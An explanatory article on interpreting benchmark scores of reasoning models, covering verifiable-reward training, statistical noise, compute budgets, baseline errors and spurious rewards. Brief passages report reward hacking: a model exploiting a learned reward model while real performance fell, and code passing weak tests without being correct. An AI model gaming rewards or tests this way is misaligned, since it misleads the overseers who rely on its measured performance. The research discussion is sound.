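# Why benchmark results for reasoning models are hard to interpret

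## How reasoning models are trained and scored

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers make one by taking a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and training it with reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics and programming tasks whose answers a program can check. They then report its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Scores climbed fast from late 2024 through 2025. One early jump came on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong US high school students. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that the general-purpose model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and the first reasoning model, o1, solved 74%.

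A jump like that shows that the model gets more of those questions right under the conditions of that test. It shows that the model has become better at mathematics, or at reasoning in general, only if the score is stable, the questions are new to the model, the grading is sound, and the skill carries over to the tasks people care about. The way developers train reasoning models makes most of these conditions harder to meet, because training rewards the same thing that most benchmarks count. The progress can still be real. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation organisation METR, find that capabilities are advancing fast and becoming harder to measure.

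### Training on answers a program can check

Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open language model. The model's training kept the usual goal of reinforcement learning for chat models but replaced the reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will like, with a function that checks answers.

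Reasoning models are trained on questions such as "What are the last two digits of 7 to the power 2026?" The last two digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 07, 49, 43, 01. Dividing 2026 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the answer is the second in the cycle, 49.

1. The model answers the question several times. Each attempt involves some randomness, so the attempts differ. Suppose there are eight, and two of them end in 49.
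2. A program compares each final answer with the stored answer. It gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.
3. The training algorithm works out how each attempt did relative to the group. This quantity is the advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that the text of attempts with a positive advantage becomes more likely and the text of attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Then it moves on to other questions.

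The third step is the core of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the reward of that attempt, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. With two right answers out of eight, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. An older algorithm, PPO, needed another network of roughly the model's own size to estimate how well an answer was likely to do. GRPO uses the group average for that purpose, which saves a lot of memory and computation. Two further terms in the formula limit how far a single update can move the model and penalise it for drifting away from a reference version.

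If the model later gets six of eight right, each right answer gets only +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73, so an attempt with the rarer outcome always leads to a larger adjustment. If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. The program doesn't check the reasoning, so an attempt that reached 49 through a mistake or a lucky guess gets the same +1.73 as a correct derivation.

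When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it said little about the algorithm but showed that accuracy on AIME rose smoothly with the amount of reinforcement learning and with test-time compute, the computation a model spends on a task when someone uses it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, and *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a detailed public account of how it was built. For an experimental version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions and applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with 16 attempts per question and 32 questions per step, for 10,400 steps. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, with more checking and backtracking, although nobody had shown it how to do either. By the end of 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy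 had called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) the "de facto new major stage" of training, in a review that Willison (2025) excerpted.

### The benchmarks and what counts as a correct answer

Six benchmarks come up again and again in the argument over reasoning models.

| Benchmark | Tasks | When an answer counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 competition mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty | The final answer matches the reference answer |
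| AIME | 15 contest problems per exam, with a new exam every year | The final number matches |
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, at the level of a PhD | The model picks the right option |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contest problems with dates, so that testers can choose recent ones | The program passes a set of tests |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real bug reports and feature requests from popular Python projects on GitHub | The failing tests now pass and no working test breaks |
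| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions by academics and other specialists, across many fields | The answer matches the reference answer |

Some of these benchmarks no longer separate strong models. DeepSeek-R1 already scored 97.3% on MATH-500, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the best scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to over 80% in one year. These benchmarks still matter here because the debates of 2025 were largely about them.

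The usual headline number is pass@1, the chance that one attempt at a task is correct. Since a model's answers vary, careful testers estimate it from many attempts. Guo and colleagues ran every AIME problem 64 times and averaged:

pass@1 = (1/k) × (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ)

where k is the number of attempts and pᵢ is 1 if attempt i is right and 0 if it is wrong. A problem that the model solves in 48 of 64 attempts contributes 0.75, and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. A related measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

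The grader decides whether an answer is right. It can be a program that compares strings or runs tests, another language model with a marking guide, or a person. The harness is everything else between the model and the test: the prompt, the tools, the limits on time and length, and the surrounding code. For a contest problem, it may be little more than a length limit and an instruction to put the final answer in a box. For SWE-bench Verified, it includes a working copy of the project and a loop in which the model reads files, edits them and runs commands. The score therefore depends on the whole setup, not just the model. Lambert makes this point at length in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from a course on training language models.

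### The same check in training and in testing

The right-hand column of the table could also describe RLVR rewards. A program that grades benchmark answers by matching a number, matching an option, or running tests can also compute rewards in training, using different questions.

Much of DeepSeek's training data closely resembles the benchmarks in the table. For reinforcement learning, Guo and colleagues used 26,000 mathematics questions, from regional contests to international olympiads, whose answers are numbers, expressions or equations. They also used 17,000 programming contest problems with hidden test cases, 8,000 bug fixes from real GitHub issues with unit tests, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. Of these, only the logic problems have no close counterpart in the table. They left out mathematical proofs because programs have difficulty checking them.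 AIME and MATH-500 also leave out proofs, so a weakness in writing them could go uncorrected in training and unnoticed in the results.

A base model is trained to predict the next piece of text, so a mathematics benchmark tests something it was not directly trained to do. After RLVR, the benchmark is more like a final exam, because the model has already practised on tens of thousands of problems in the same format.

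DeepSeek's gains fit this pattern, with scores rising most on tasks where answers were quick to check and the model had more training. Between DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier chat model, and R1, the AIME score rose from 39.2% to 79.8% and the LiveCodeBench score from 36.2% to 65.9%. The SWE-bench Verified score rose only from 42.0% to 49.2%. Guo and colleagues attribute this smaller gain to having done little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks, because running the tests for software projects takes so long.

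*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compares a hypothetical model that has seen three grade-school mathematics problems with one that has seen 10,000. The first may need real step-by-step search to solve its next problem, while the second may need only a familiar pattern, but each gets credit for one correct answer. People also get good at mathematics through practice, and nobody doubts an olympiad medallist's ability because they have worked through thousands of old problems. DeepSeek took its mathematics questions for reinforcement learning only from contests before 2023, so this stage of training did not include the 2024 exam, although the base model had read web text up to July 2024. In its 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero learned something that worked on problems outside its practice set, but it is unclear how different the problems can be before it stops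 working.

Developers like checkable tasks because the alternative, a learned reward model, has often failed. When Guo and colleagues used one to judge helpfulness, they saw a run in which the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. The model had learned to produce whatever the reward model scored highly. A fixed checking program has no learned scoring to exploit in this way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which counts mathematics, code, formal logic, factual lookup and games among the verifiable domains, names only one remaining failure mode: solutions that pass the check without being correct. If the test suite is weak, training will reward incorrect code that passes it, and a benchmark with equally weak tests will count the same code as a success.

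Training and testing have since moved closer together. Lambert describes public libraries with more than 2,500 checkable environments that developers can use for either purpose. He also reports that laboratories guide their work with around 50 internal tests and publish a selection of public benchmark results at the end. In a later essay, *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026), Lambert notes that it is much clearer how to raise scores than how to build meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

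### Who relies on the scores

Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that laboratories promote new models with coding scores and that customers use the same scores to choose products. Any company that bought an AI tool because of its SWE-bench Verified score relied on a benchmark that OpenAI released in August 2024 and retired eighteen months later, in February 2026.

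Researchers use benchmark scores to decide which training methods work, so a misleading benchmark can misdirect a whole line of research. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025), a review of about 100 studies that criticize benchmarks, finds that benchmarks also play a growing part in regulatory frameworks and warns against trusting them too much there.

Accurate measurement probably matters most where developers use it to decide whether it is safe to continue. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on capability and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. One candidate measure is pretraining loss, which tracks how well a base model predicts text. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that this number does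 not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. Practice on benchmark-like tasks during that stage therefore cannot inflate it, but it also leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds to a model's skill at science or programming. To measure that, developers still have to test the finished model on tasks.

### From a score to a claim about ability

When o1 outscored a group of experts with PhDs on GPQA Diamond, OpenAI cautioned that the result showed only that o1 was better at "some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve", not that it was more capable than a PhD in all respects. Whether the score supports the broader claim is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The concept comes from psychology, where researchers had to justify tests for qualities, such as personality, that they couldn't observe directly.

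*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) splits a benchmark into four parts: a phenomenon (say, mathematical reasoning), a task that stands in for it (contest problems), a metric (the share of exact matches) and a claim about the phenomenon. Each step can go wrong on its own. In the paper's AIME example, contestants may not use calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a high score does not predict how a model will cope with large, awkward numbers.

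Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 81% relied at least partly on exact matching, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and just over half offered any evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure. These percentages are rough because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, and the sample mostly predates reasoning models. Still, they suggest that benchmark scores often gave weak support for the claims based on them even before RLVR. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist and the author of a new book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable.

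A reasoning model's score of 74% on AIME supports the claim that it is good at mathematics, or that it is useful to a working mathematician, only if several conditions all hold. Stronger claims depend on more conditions.

1. The number is stable, so that another run with other reasonable settings, or in another harness, would give about the same score.
2. The model had not already met the questions, their answers or close copies of them in its training data.
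3. The developer did not raise the score by training on material made to resemble this particular benchmark.
4. Training gave the model something that the base model lacked, if the claim is about a new ability and not just about getting the answer right more often.
5. The grader accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones.
6. The model solved the task instead of finding a way around it, and it behaves in the test as it would in ordinary use.
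7. The skill carries over from mathematics and code to other kinds of problem.
8. It also carries over to work that arrives without an answer key, where someone has to decide what a good result would even be.

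## Why one model can have many scores

The same model may score 50% on a benchmark in one test and 43% or 58% in another. Some of this variation is random, and some comes from settings that launch announcements seldom mention. For reasoning models, the most important of these settings is often how much computation the tester allows per question.

### How much of a score is luck

The questions in a benchmark are a small sample of those its makers could have asked. AIME 2024, as researchers use it, has only 30, from that year's two exams. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

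SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is roughly how far the score typically lies from the one the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. For a score of 50% on the 30 questions in AIME, it is √(0.25 / 30) = 0.091, or about 9 percentage points. For the same score on the 500 questions in MATH-500, it is √(0.25 / 500) = 0.022, or about 2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so 50% on AIME is compatible with a true level from 32% to 68%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error with every score.

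GPT-4o scored 12% on AIME and o1 scored 74%. Even if each model had answered every question only once, that gap would be about six times the standard error of the difference, so luck can't explain it. A five-point gain on the same exam is, by itself, very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

Averaging over many attempts, as DeepSeek did with R1, removes only part of this luck. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of noise that a single run mixes together: variation between attempts at the same question, and variation due to which questions happen to be in the test. For K attempts at each of n questions,

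SE² = (V_questions + V_attempts / K) / n

where V_questions is the variance of the model's success rate from one question to another, and V_attempts is the average variance between attempts at one question. More attempts shrink only V_attempts / K.

Suppose a 30-problem benchmark has ten problems the model always solves, ten it never solves, and ten it solves half the time. V_questions is then 0.167 and V_attempts is 0.083. With one attempt per problem, the standard error is 9.1 points. With 64 attempts per problem, the part due to attempts falls from 5.3 points to 0.7, but the part due to having only 30 problems stays at 7.5 points and can be reduced only by adding problems.

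A tester who treats those 64 × 30 = 1,920 attempts as separate questions will report a standard error of 1.1 points, less than a sixth of the right figure. Miller found a similar problem in real results, where standard errors that allowed for groups of related questions were sometimes over three times as large as those that did not. The mistake seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing (2026) as finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

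Testers can compare two models more precisely on the same test by looking at the differences question by question instead of comparing two averages, because a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. Suppose one model solves 350 of 500 questions and another solves 365, a gap of 3 points. If the scores are treated as separate results, the standard error of the gap is 2.9 points, so the gap could easily be luck. But suppose the models disagree on only 45 questions, with the second model alone solving 30 and the first alone solving 15. The standard error of the gap is then only 1.3 points, and the second model is probably better at this kind of question. Wang reports that paired comparisons can detect differences several times smaller than unpaired ones can.

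Public rankings often don't test whether the gaps between models are statistically significant. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such tests, re-analyses one public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking are not significant.

### Twenty runs of nine models

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much reasoning models' scores vary from run to run. They ran each of nine open models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, 20 times on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, a 40-problem set from another school contest. Between runs they changed only the random seed, the number that starts the random choices a model makes as it writes.

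They report that the resulting spread has a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points. The standard deviations in their own results table are smaller, mostly 2 to 9 points on AIME, so the higher figures probably describe something closer to the gap between good and bad runs. With either range, one run of AIME can't distinguish models that score a few points apart. The variation fell sharply when they averaged ten runs, and they recommend at least that many for small benchmarks.

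They then varied the settings that papers choose differently or leave out.

- Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely next word. Moving it between 0 and 1 changed scores by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures tended to give better scores that varied more. A related setting, top-p, which cuts off the least likely words, accounted for up to 8 points.
- Changing the prompt mattered too. Models with chat training did best with a mathematics prompt inside their usual chat format, and did worse when the testers left that format out.
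- A low limit on answer length cut off the reasoning before the model reached an answer.
- The same model on five computer clusters gave AIME scores up to 8 points apart. Chips differ in how they round and add numbers, and a tiny difference can tip the choice between two almost equally likely words, after which a long chain of reasoning goes somewhere else.
- Switching between two common software packages for evaluation left one model's AIME score at 26.6% and took another's from 22.2% to 17.7%.

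Some of the hardware effect is probably also luck. With ten runs per cluster and a standard deviation of 6 points between runs, the highest and lowest of the five cluster averages would typically differ by about 4 points even on identical machines.

Hochlehnert and colleagues surveyed published results for a group of models and found that developers had used temperatures from 0 to 0.7, length limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and from one to 64 attempts per problem. Because of these differences, the researchers retested a larger group of models on six mathematics benchmarks, using the same software and hardware for all of them and the best settings for each.

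A popular recipe in early 2025 was to apply more reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's answers. Many of the gains that Hochlehnert and colleagues checked came from this recipe. The starting model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024. Three models from the Open-RS project scored between 28.9% and 31.3%. Their developers had reported large gains, but these differences are well within the noise. DeepScaleR reached 37.0%, and it gained about as much on AIME 2025, from 22.3% to 30.3%. Over ten runs each, both of its gains are more than three times their standard error. Hochlehnert and colleagues considered it the only one of these models with robust gains across the benchmarks.

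Reinforcement learning did better when it started from a base model. On MATH-500, one method took Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 64.3% to 79.4%. Open Reasoner Zero, trained from a general Qwen base model, also beat Alibaba's chat version of that model on five of the six benchmarks. Training models to imitate worked solutions gave the most dependable gains, and Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that it is the more mature method. The comparison isn't clean, though, because several of those models learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, which gained much of its skill from reinforcement learning on a far larger scale. The study shows that many small improvements from academic projects were noise, but it doesn't cast doubt on R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9%.

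Larger models' scores also vary between runs. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which covers Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter reasoning models, gives results from 50 runs each of several models on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with each model's prompt and temperature held fixed. A 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored anywhere from 30% to 70%, and OpenAI's o3-mini ranged from 70% to 100%. Even averages of five runs could differ by 5 to 10 points from one set to the next, which makes many of the side-by-side tables in model announcements unreliable. Phi-4-reasoning's standard deviation was 6.3 points on AIME 2025 but only 0.5 on Omni-MATH, which has over 4,000 problems.

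The repeated runs also strengthened some conclusions. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the stronger of the two Microsoft models, averaged 78.0%, while the 70-billion-parameter model, five times its size, averaged 51.5%. The two models' runs barely overlapped, so one lucky run does not explain the smaller model's lead.

Luck distorts scores more when developers use a benchmark to choose which version of a model to publish. A training run produces many saved versions, and the team keeps the one that scores highest. If ten versions are equally good and their measured scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score will on average be almost 8 points too high. Abdin and colleagues chose the final version of Phi-4-reasoning-plus by its AIME 2024 score, so its average on AIME 2025 is safer to quote.

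### When the starting model scores too low

Papers on RLVR usually report a gain, the score after training minus the score before it. Anything that lowers the "before" score makes the method look better.

Answer format can easily change a model's score. Suppose a base model solves 60 of 100 problems but puts only 45 of those answers in the box that the grader checks, so it scores 45%. During training, answers outside the box earn no reward, so the model soon learns to use the box every time. If it now solves 63 problems, the paper reports a gain of 18 points, of which 15 come from formatting. The wrong prompt template has a similar effect. Some base models, such as Qwen2.5-Math, may do better with the bare question than with a chat format they never learned, so using the same prompt for every model can lower the baseline score.

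In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) looked for this problem in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, some of which reported gains from training with a single example or with random rewards. They compared each paper's starting scores with those published by the models' makers or standardised tests. Most of the papers had substantially under-reported the starting model's score. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when measured properly, so better prompts, answer parsing, temperature or length limits would have achieved as much without training.

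The best-known of the seven trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and reported a gain of 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 28.8 points with correct rewards. It reported the model's starting score as about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same model at 64.3%. Against that higher baseline, the gains shrink to about 6 points with random rewards and 14 with correct ones.

This subtraction has its own weakness, because it takes the "before" score from one test setup and the "after" score from another. A setup that adds 15 points to the starting model's score might also add some to the trained model's. Checking this would require running both models through the same harness, but at the time the trained models were often not public. Chandak and colleagues therefore showed only that these papers had not established how much their methods helped, not that the methods did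 nothing. They asked that future papers include the trained models and every answer behind the reported scores.

### Buying a higher score

Even with a sound baseline and many repeated runs, a tester can raise a model's score by letting it use more computation per question. There are several ways to do this.

The simplest way to make a model reason for longer is to raise the limit on its chain of reasoning, or to choose a higher effort setting if the developer offers one. Some training has the same effect. Phi-4-reasoning-plus differs from Phi-4-reasoning only by a short extra round of reinforcement learning on mathematics. It scored 15 points higher on AIME 2025, and its answers were about one and a half times as long across benchmarks. On calendar planning and mazes, the longer answers were no more accurate. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from better reasoning and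 how much from longer reasoning, because training is partly meant to teach a model to use a long chain well. Anyone comparing the two models still needs to know both their scores and the lengths of their answers.

In **majority voting**, the model answers a question many times and the harness submits the most common answer. Noam Brown's Stanford lecture *RL for LLMs* (2026) gives an example from before reasoning models. Voting raised the score of Google's Minerva on the MATH benchmark from 33.6% to 50.3%, and the benefit levelled off before 100 samples. It levels off because voting can only find the answer the model gives most often. A large vote almost always succeeds if the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and scatters the rest over many wrong ones, but it almost always fails if the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time.

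In **best-of-n** scoring, the model makes n attempts and something picks the best one. With a perfect picker, a model that solves a question 30% of the time has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of solving it in five attempts. For code, a test suite can come close to a perfect picker, but a user with an open question must rely on a judge that makes mistakes. Best-of-n scores can keep rising even when n is already very large. METR (2026), in a research note on metrics of model ability, quotes figures for the programming system AlphaCode, whose score rose from close to 0% with one attempt to over 15% with 1,000 and over 30% with a million.

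A tester can also change the harness, for instance by allowing more submissions, giving feedback, or summarising earlier work when a task exceeds the model's context window. METR counts best-of-n as a harness choice too. *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a guide by a software practitioner, describes laboratories that delete test cases they consider unfair, add instructions to handle a particular test's quirks, or report the consensus of several parallel agents as a single run.

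The most thorough measurements of this come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks, and added earlier results on two sets of cybersecurity tasks. The models could submit answers repeatedly. In one condition they received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other they received only confirmation that it had been saved.

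The extra budget helped more on some benchmarks than on others. Raising it from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million also added about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but that figure is very rough because the sample had only 12 problems. Scores hardly changed on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, or on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified. Testers already allow up to about 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro.

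On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it wasn't. Even the 9-point gain would partly disappear in ordinary use, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was correct, including one that the model later replaced with a wrong answer. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks.

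### How a ranking can flip

Suppose two models take the same test at three budgets. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 5 points to model A's score and 12 to model B's.

| Budget per question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 50% | 40% |
| $1 | 55% | 52% |
| $10 | 60% | 64% |

Model A leads on a budget of $1, but model B overtakes it at about $2.70 and is 4 points ahead at $10. A company launching model A could still publish a chart that shows it 8 points ahead, with every number correct, by running model A at $10 and taking model B's score from an announcement that used $1.

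The same mismatch can occur between a model and its own earlier version. In the position paper *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a recurring pattern in which papers report pass@k for the trained model but allow the base model far fewer attempts. By best-of-n arithmetic, scoring the same model on five attempts instead of one can raise its score by over 50 points. They want papers to give both models the same number of attempts and plot accuracy against that number. Researchers also use such plots to argue about whether training adds new abilities.

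Tu and colleagues re-ran seven trained models under one setup to see how far published scores depend on such choices. They used the same answer checker, matched limits and an average of 32 attempts per problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues had already re-tested three of the seven, so the two sets of results can be compared on AIME 2024.

| Model | Developers' figure | Re-test with 10 runs | Re-test with 32 runs |
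|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.1% | 37.0% | 38.5% |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.3% | 34.7% | 31.5% |
| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.7% | 29.7% | 30.9% |

The two re-tests come within about 3 points of each other, and both are well below what the developers reported. With enough runs and a fixed setup, different groups can get nearly the same score even on a 30-question exam. Open-RS3 had the highest reported score of the three models but the lowest score in the re-tests, where it was barely ahead of the model it started from.

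Of the 14 published scores Tu and colleagues checked, six were higher in the re-run, including one model's AMC 2023 result, which rose from 79.3% to 85.7%. On average, the published scores were only about 2 points too high. But on AIME 2024, the benchmark such papers usually lead with, they were too high for six of the seven models, as one would expect if developers tend to publish their luckier runs.

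Tu and colleagues say that several well-known gains shrink or vanish under matched conditions. Their re-runs support only part of this claim, because they include the trained models but not the base models. The re-runs show that scores depend on the setup, and Tu and colleagues present them as evidence of that. For the claim about gains, they rely more on other studies, including that of Hochlehnert and colleagues. They accept that RLVR works in verifiable domains and object mainly to how researchers measure it.

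A model's score can also rise because it guesses more often. Most benchmarks give no credit for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but can't lower it. On a set of factual questions, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model left 2,492 without a usable answer, and a version with reasoning training left 63. On the questions that both models answered, accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% before the training and 17.1% after. Training by imitating R1's solutions had the same effect as reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's large models did become more accurate on the shared questions, from 27.5% for DeepSeek-V3 to 34.6% for R1, while the number of unanswered questions fell from 480 to 81.

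An ordinary score can rise even when a model gives many more wrong answers. If a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 300 right, it scores 30%. If it then guesses at the other 400 and gets 40 right, it scores 34%, but its wrong answers rise from 300 to 660. Tu and colleagues therefore ask for the number of unanswered questions, and the accuracy on questions both models attempted, alongside each score.

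### The case for a curve

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the first half of 2026, it published the usual table of one score per model for each benchmark. GPT-5.5 was only a few points ahead of GPT-5.4 on some benchmarks, and people were sceptical at first. Brown, who works on reasoning at OpenAI, described the episode in a podcast interview, No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026). The table did not show how long each model had thought, and GPT-5.4 at its highest setting took much longer to answer than GPT-5.5. Brown said that GPT-5.5 was substantially better when both models had equal thinking time. Users came to the same view within hours of trying it.

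Brown has an interest in that conclusion, but the missing information is a real gap in how companies present models, and it is common even in careful reports. Abdin and colleagues give the temperature, number of runs and standard deviation for the models they tested themselves, but the same table takes several rivals' scores from other developers' reports and gives no spread for them. In February 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week, and Lambert recalls that their benchmark scores were too close to show which model to use.

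Brown argues more broadly that no single number describes a model any more, a point he also made in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the ICML machine learning conference. In 2022, testers could let a model work until it stopped improving, because that happened early. GPT-3 could do little more with $10 million than with $10. Recent models with suitable harnesses can keep improving on some benchmarks for weeks, so waiting for improvement to stop is no longer practical. Brown concludes that testers should either fix and state a budget or plot the score against tokens, money or time.

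The stakes are higher for safety tests. According to Brown's lecture, laboratories typically check for dangerous capabilities with budgets below $100, while a government could spend $10 million on the same task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of cybersecurity task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the time horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend across models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so the cap affected both how capable the models appeared and how fast they appeared to be improving.

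The results from McFadyen and colleagues limit Brown's claim. One score at a reasonable budget describes a model well enough where the curve is flat, as on HealthBench, but the published score is only a lower bound where the curve is still rising. Newer models tended to gain more from large budgets, mainly because they could solve harder tasks and did so more reliably. A low budget cap is therefore likely to understate what the newest models can do more than it does for older ones.

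Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that larger tasks take more work for people too, so a rising curve doesn't necessarily mean that the model's results come only from extra spending. If a task that takes a person ten times as long also costs the model ten times as much, the model's cost relative to the person hasn't changed. AISI found roughly this relationship in 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. Extra spending is more suspect when the task stays the same size and the model needs more and more attempts to complete it.

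Anyone who wants a short summary of a curve has to decide which part of it matters. METR sets out the main options, and the two invented models above show how these can produce different rankings. With a budget of $1, model A scores higher. Model B is cheaper for reaching a score of 60%, at about $4.60 against $10, but model A is cheaper for reaching 50%, at $0.10 against about $0.68. Another option is to compare the cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of succeeding. A model that costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time costs $2 per success, while one that costs $1.50 per attempt and succeeds nine times in ten costs about $1.67. This measure makes sense only if someone can tell a success from a failure, as with code that has good tests.

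The curves are expensive to measure. Running a model once with a large budget and recording its score along the way would be cheaper, but may not show how it would score with smaller budgets. METR warns that an agent that expects to work for a week may start differently from one that expects to stop after a day, so its score after the first day may be lower than it would have been with a one-day budget.

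## What leaked test questions do to reinforcement learning results

Training data sometimes contains a benchmark's questions, answers or close copies of them, which researchers call contamination. A model trained on this data can score well on the benchmark without being good at the skill it tests. Researchers usually treat contamination as a problem for rankings, because it can put one model unfairly ahead of another. In 2025 it also misled researchers studying training methods. Many groups were testing new kinds of RLVR on the same family of models and the same few benchmarks. Then an experiment with deliberately useless rewards produced gains almost as large as those from correct rewards.

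### Training with random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps on a public collection of mathematics problems, changing only the rule for rewarding an attempt between runs. The untrained model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 in their setup. Their paper was the best-known of the seven that Chandak and colleagues criticized for low starting scores.

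| Reward | An attempt earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | its answer is right | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the one the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | its answer matches a majority answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it has something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

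Random rewards carry no information about which attempts are right, so the model should have learned nothing from them. This holds even if most of the rewarded attempts happen to be right, because most of the penalised ones are then right too. Yet Shao and colleagues got similar gains when each attempt had a 70%, 30% or only 0.1% chance of being rewarded. Never rewarding any attempt changed nothing, as expected when every attempt earns the same reward.

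Random rewards helped much less on newer questions. On AIME 2024, random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, which was written after the model's training data ended, correct rewards clearly helped most, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

The effect also depended on the model. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on general Qwen2.5 models, Meta's Llama 3 models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 models. Incorrect rewards also helped the general Qwen models. With random or incorrect rewards, the Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse. The OLMo models improved significantly only with correct rewards.

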